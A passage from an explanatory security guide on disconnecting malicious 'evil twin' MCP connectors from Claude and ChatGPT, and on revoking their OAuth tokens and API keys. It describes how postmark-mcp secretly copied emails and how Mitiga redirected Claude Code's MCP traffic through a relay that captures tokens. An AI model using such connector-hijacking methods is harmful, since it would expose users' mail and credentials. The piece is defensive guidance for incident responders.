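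Koi caught postmark-mcp when its software flagged a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16 and its researchers then read the code. Nobody outside the publisher can compare versions of a remote server's code this way. A company could instead plant a canary, for example by sending an invented password through the integration and watching for attempts to use it. An attempt could expose a thief, but the absence of one wouldn't show that the integration is safe, because a thief might never try the password.

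### Eight things to remove

"Removing" a twin can refer to at least eight different actions, and no single person controls them all.

| What someone removes | Who can do it | What survives if they stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Directory listing | The directory's operator or the publisher | Existing connections, installed copies and listings elsewhere |
| Downloadable package | The package catalogue or the publisher | Copies already on users' machines |
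| Installed copy | The user or the company's IT staff | The settings entry, which may download the package again, and any process still running |
| Running process | The user or IT staff | The settings entry, which can start the program again |
| Connection in the assistant | The user, or an administrator for the organisation | The twin's own access to outside accounts |
| OAuth grant | The user or an administrator at the service that issued it | Some unexpired access tokens, and all API keys |
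| API keys | Whoever manages the account at the service that issued them | OAuth grants and other keys |
| Anything left on the machine | IT staff | Credentials and data the attacker already has |

When Koi asked the publisher of postmark-mcp for an explanation, the publisher didn't answer and deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but versions already on people's machines could keep sending blind copies of emails. The deletion also made it harder for users to find out what they had been running.

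Deleting a settings entry may not stop a program that is already running. In *How do I disconnect Remote MCP from my AI client?*, Olamolu tells customers of Remote, an employment services company, to remove its server from Claude Code or Cursor and then restart that app. The restart matters more with a local twin, whose process may continue until the assistant closes. A restart won't remove malware that starts on its own. SmartLoader, the malware in the FakeGit campaign, sets up scheduled tasks so that it can run again later.

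Disabling an app in ChatGPT blocks the functions that depend on it, but OpenAI says this does not necessarily uninstall the plugin that contains the app. Skills in the plugin that work without the app can also remain. A malicious plugin could use them to keep influencing the assistant's answers after losing access to the user's email, so the administrator needs to check the plugin as well as the app.

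A new restriction may not affect old connections either. If a company on the Enterprise plan discovers that employees have connected their work mailboxes to personal ChatGPT accounts, it can ask OpenAI to block such connections for accounts on its email domain. OpenAI then refuses new connections but doesn't automatically disconnect existing ones. Claude has the same gap, according to Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise*, and doesn't notify administrators when it blocks someone. Both restrictions cover only a list of supported services, such as Gmail and Slack, so connecting an unlisted twin wouldn't trigger them.

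### What "Disconnect" does in ChatGPT and Claude

Disconnecting an account in ChatGPT stops future access through that account, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. Other connections can remain, such as a second mailbox the user connected or a connection an administrator manages for the workspace. Uninstalling the plugin can disconnect every account connected through it.

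According to Anthropic, clicking "Disconnect" in Claude immediately removes Claude's access and deletes the connection's tokens from Anthropic's systems. Desktop extensions run on the user's computer and keep their credentials there. Administrators can revoke these extensions too.

Neither button revokes the MCP server's separate grant to use the mailbox, which is the access that matters most with a twin. A twin with such a grant can keep reading mail, and the user has less reason to suspect it because the connector has disappeared from the list.

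Anthropic says users can also revoke access in the outside service's own settings. Users who connected a twin should look there for the twin's application as well as Claude's. The twin's application may be listed under the name of the product it imitates.

Genuine publishers' instructions can give users the wrong idea about how to revoke access. Sitebulb, which makes website-auditing software, tells customers that removing its connector from the assistant is the "complete revocation path". That works for Sitebulb because the connector gives the assistant access to data that Sitebulb already holds. PriceLabs' *Disconnect from Claude* tells users to disconnect both in Claude and in their PriceLabs account for a full removal, which is the safer habit to learn.

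Disconnecting the twin also leaves earlier conversations in place, as well as saved files and memories in ChatGPT. These may contain text that the twin supplied, such as a false support number or a malicious link. Someone has to find and delete that text.

An administrator can cut off an evil twin for a whole organisation. In Claude, an owner can remove the connector for everyone at once, and members have to reconnect if the owner adds it again. An owner can also set all the connector's tools to "Blocked", which members can't override. If a member requests a connector that turns out to be fake, the owner can decline the request and block further ones. In ChatGPT, an administrator can disable an app for the workspace.

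OpenAI's instructions cover disabling a connector in one workspace at a time, and Anthropic's cover removal by a user or an organisation's owner. Neither set describes a control that disconnects a malicious integration for every customer. Both companies could probably block a remote server's address, since the calls come from their own machines, but a customer shouldn't rely on them doing so quickly. Removing a listing from the directory would not by itself stop those calls.

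### Ending OAuth access

RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), defines a standard procedure for cancelling OAuth tokens. Software notifies an address on the authorization server that it no longer needs a token, and the server invalidates that token and, where applicable, others based on the same grant. For example, Savee, a site for collecting design ideas, asks AI assistants to send it the user's refresh token in this way when the user disconnects.

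The procedure has to be started by the software that holds the token. Claude or ChatGPT can use it to cancel a token for an MCP server. But the twin holds the token for the user's mailbox, and its publisher does not intend to cancel it. The user or an administrator has to revoke the twin's access in the email service's settings.

Even then, an access token may keep working for a while. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a service that receives one of these tokens checks its digital signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself. The service doesn't check with Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system, for later changes. If an administrator disables a user's account and revokes their sessions, the refresh tokens stop working, but an access token the attacker already holds remains valid until it expires.

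According to Microsoft, an access token expires an hour after it is issued by default. Suppose a twin obtains a new access token at 10:00 and an administrator revokes the user's sessions at 10:10. The twin can't get another token, but it can use the current one for another 50 minutes, which is long enough for a program to copy a great deal of email.

Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, which notifies a service of events such as revocation while a token is still valid. Tokens can then last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft no longer relies on a short lifetime to end access. The software using the token has to support the feature, and a twin's publisher writes that software. Without support, tokens last one hour by default, so a company should assume that a twin might keep access for an hour after revocation.

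IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, proposes a request that names a user and starts revoking all of that user's tokens at a service. This would help a company that can't find all the tokens because it doesn't know which integrations an employee approved. It would also disconnect genuine integrations, which seems reasonable in an emergency.

Some companies can shorten the wait for access to expire by authorising Claude's connectors centrally through an identity provider. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that this makes renewing access easy enough for administrators to use shorter-lived tokens. Existing sessions still end only when the access token expires or someone revokes it. At launch, the feature supported one identity provider, Okta, and seven connectors. Central authorisation wouldn't end a twin's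 separate access to a mailbox, but it might make the twin easier to spot. If all the company's genuine connectors appear automatically, one that requires an individual sign-in should look odd.

API keys can be more disruptive to replace. If a whole organisation shares one key in Claude, an owner can't change it on an existing connector. The owner has to remove the connector and add it again with the new key, and every member then has to reconnect.

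### When replacing a token gives the attacker a new one

Replacing stolen tokens, the standard practice, can fail if the attacker still controls the connection. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (May 2026) shows this with a genuine integration for Atlassian, whose products companies use to track work and share documents.

Claude Code keeps the addresses of its MCP servers in a settings file on the user's computer. Mitiga's researchers created an npm package that changed these settings during installation, so that Claude Code sent its Atlassian traffic through a relay they controlled. The relay could capture the token in that traffic. The integration still worked, so the user had no reason to investigate.

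If the user replaced the token, the new one passed through the relay too. If they corrected the server's address, a script changed it back the next time Claude Code loaded. The user therefore had to remove the script and restore the address before signing in again.

The attack wasn't obvious in Atlassian's log either. The researchers had Claude use the captured token, and the log recorded a real user and a network address belonging to Anthropic, as it might during normal use. Mitiga advises companies to watch for changes to Claude Code's settings, unfamiliar server addresses, and activity that doesn't fit the user's usual work.

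Mitiga reported the problem to Anthropic on 10 April 2026, and Anthropic classified it as out of scope two days later. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking*, the reason was that the user had already consented to what might follow. Mitiga considers this defensible because an attacker who can run code on a computer can also do many other things. That seems fair as a decision about who is responsible for the flaw, but companies still need to know that their usual clean-up could fail.

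Mitiga reports no real victims, and the Atlassian integration was not a twin. But an unsandboxed local twin runs with the user's privileges, so it could make the same changes. A user who then uninstalled the twin and replaced the tokens might still leave a genuine integration connected through the attacker's relay.

### A company finds a fake email connector

Suppose a company with a Claude Team plan checks its inventory and asks its email provider about one of the connectors. The provider says it has never published a connector. An owner added the connector six weeks ago, and 30 employees have since let its remote server read and send their email. One developer also installed a local version and put an API key in its settings.

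The company could respond in six steps:

1. **Contain the twin.** The owner blocks all the connector's tools in Claude. The email administrator blocks the twin's application at the email service, if the service allows it. IT staff take the developer's computer off the network. They save the connector's address, the list of connected accounts, the local package and the relevant logs.
2. **Remove it.** The owner removes the connector for the whole organisation. IT staff delete the local version and its settings entry, then look for altered settings, scheduled tasks and other programs. If they can't tell what it did, they reinstall the computer's system. Employees check their personal assistant accounts for the same connector.
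3. **Revoke its access.** The email administrator ends all 30 grants and any related sessions, and notes the time. Unless the service confirms that it has stopped the access tokens too, the company treats the mailboxes as exposed until those tokens expire.
4. **Replace credentials.** Working from a clean computer, staff cancel the developer's API key and create a new one. They also replace any other keys the local version could read, and any passwords or keys that employees sent or received by email.
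5. **Check for copied data.** Investigators compare the assistant's tool calls with the email service's records. They also look for new forwarding rules, unexpected sent messages, and suspicious text in conversations or memories.
6. **Notify those affected.** The company tells employees, the people whose data was exposed and any authorities it has to inform. It also reports the twin to the real email provider, Anthropic, and any directory or package catalogue that offers it.

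The company should block the tools before removing the connector, because blocking them stops new requests and keeps the list of connected accounts. It should also save a copy of the package before contacting the publisher, because postmark-mcp disappeared soon after Koi's enquiry. It should block access at the email service before the later steps, because the remote server can use its mailbox tokens without Claude.

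The company must clean the computer before entering new credentials on it, because doing so while the attacker still controls it could repeat the mistake in Mitiga's demonstration. The company can safely cancel an old key before then, and should do so during containment if an attacker is actively using it.

The mailbox grants also have to be revoked before employees reset their other passwords. Many services send reset links by email, and a twin that still has mailbox access could read them. If the local version installed a password stealer, changing passwords won't be enough. Island advises victims of the FakeGit malware to also revoke browser sessions, OAuth grants, API tokens and other credentials, because the malware steals signed-in sessions.

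The check for copied data is likely to produce a range. Suppose the tool-call logs show that 2,400 emails passed through the connector, while the 30 mailboxes contain 600,000. The twin received the 2,400, and its mailbox tokens may have let it read the rest. Detailed access records from the email service could narrow the range. Without them, the company can't rule out that the publisher copied all 600,000, and revoking the twin's access won't delete any copies.

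Notification comes last in the list because the company first needs to know whom to tell and what to tell them. But it should tell its lawyers about the twin on the first day, because a legal deadline may pass before the investigation is complete. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. The company should also tell the email provider early, so that the provider can warn other customers who still have the twin connected.
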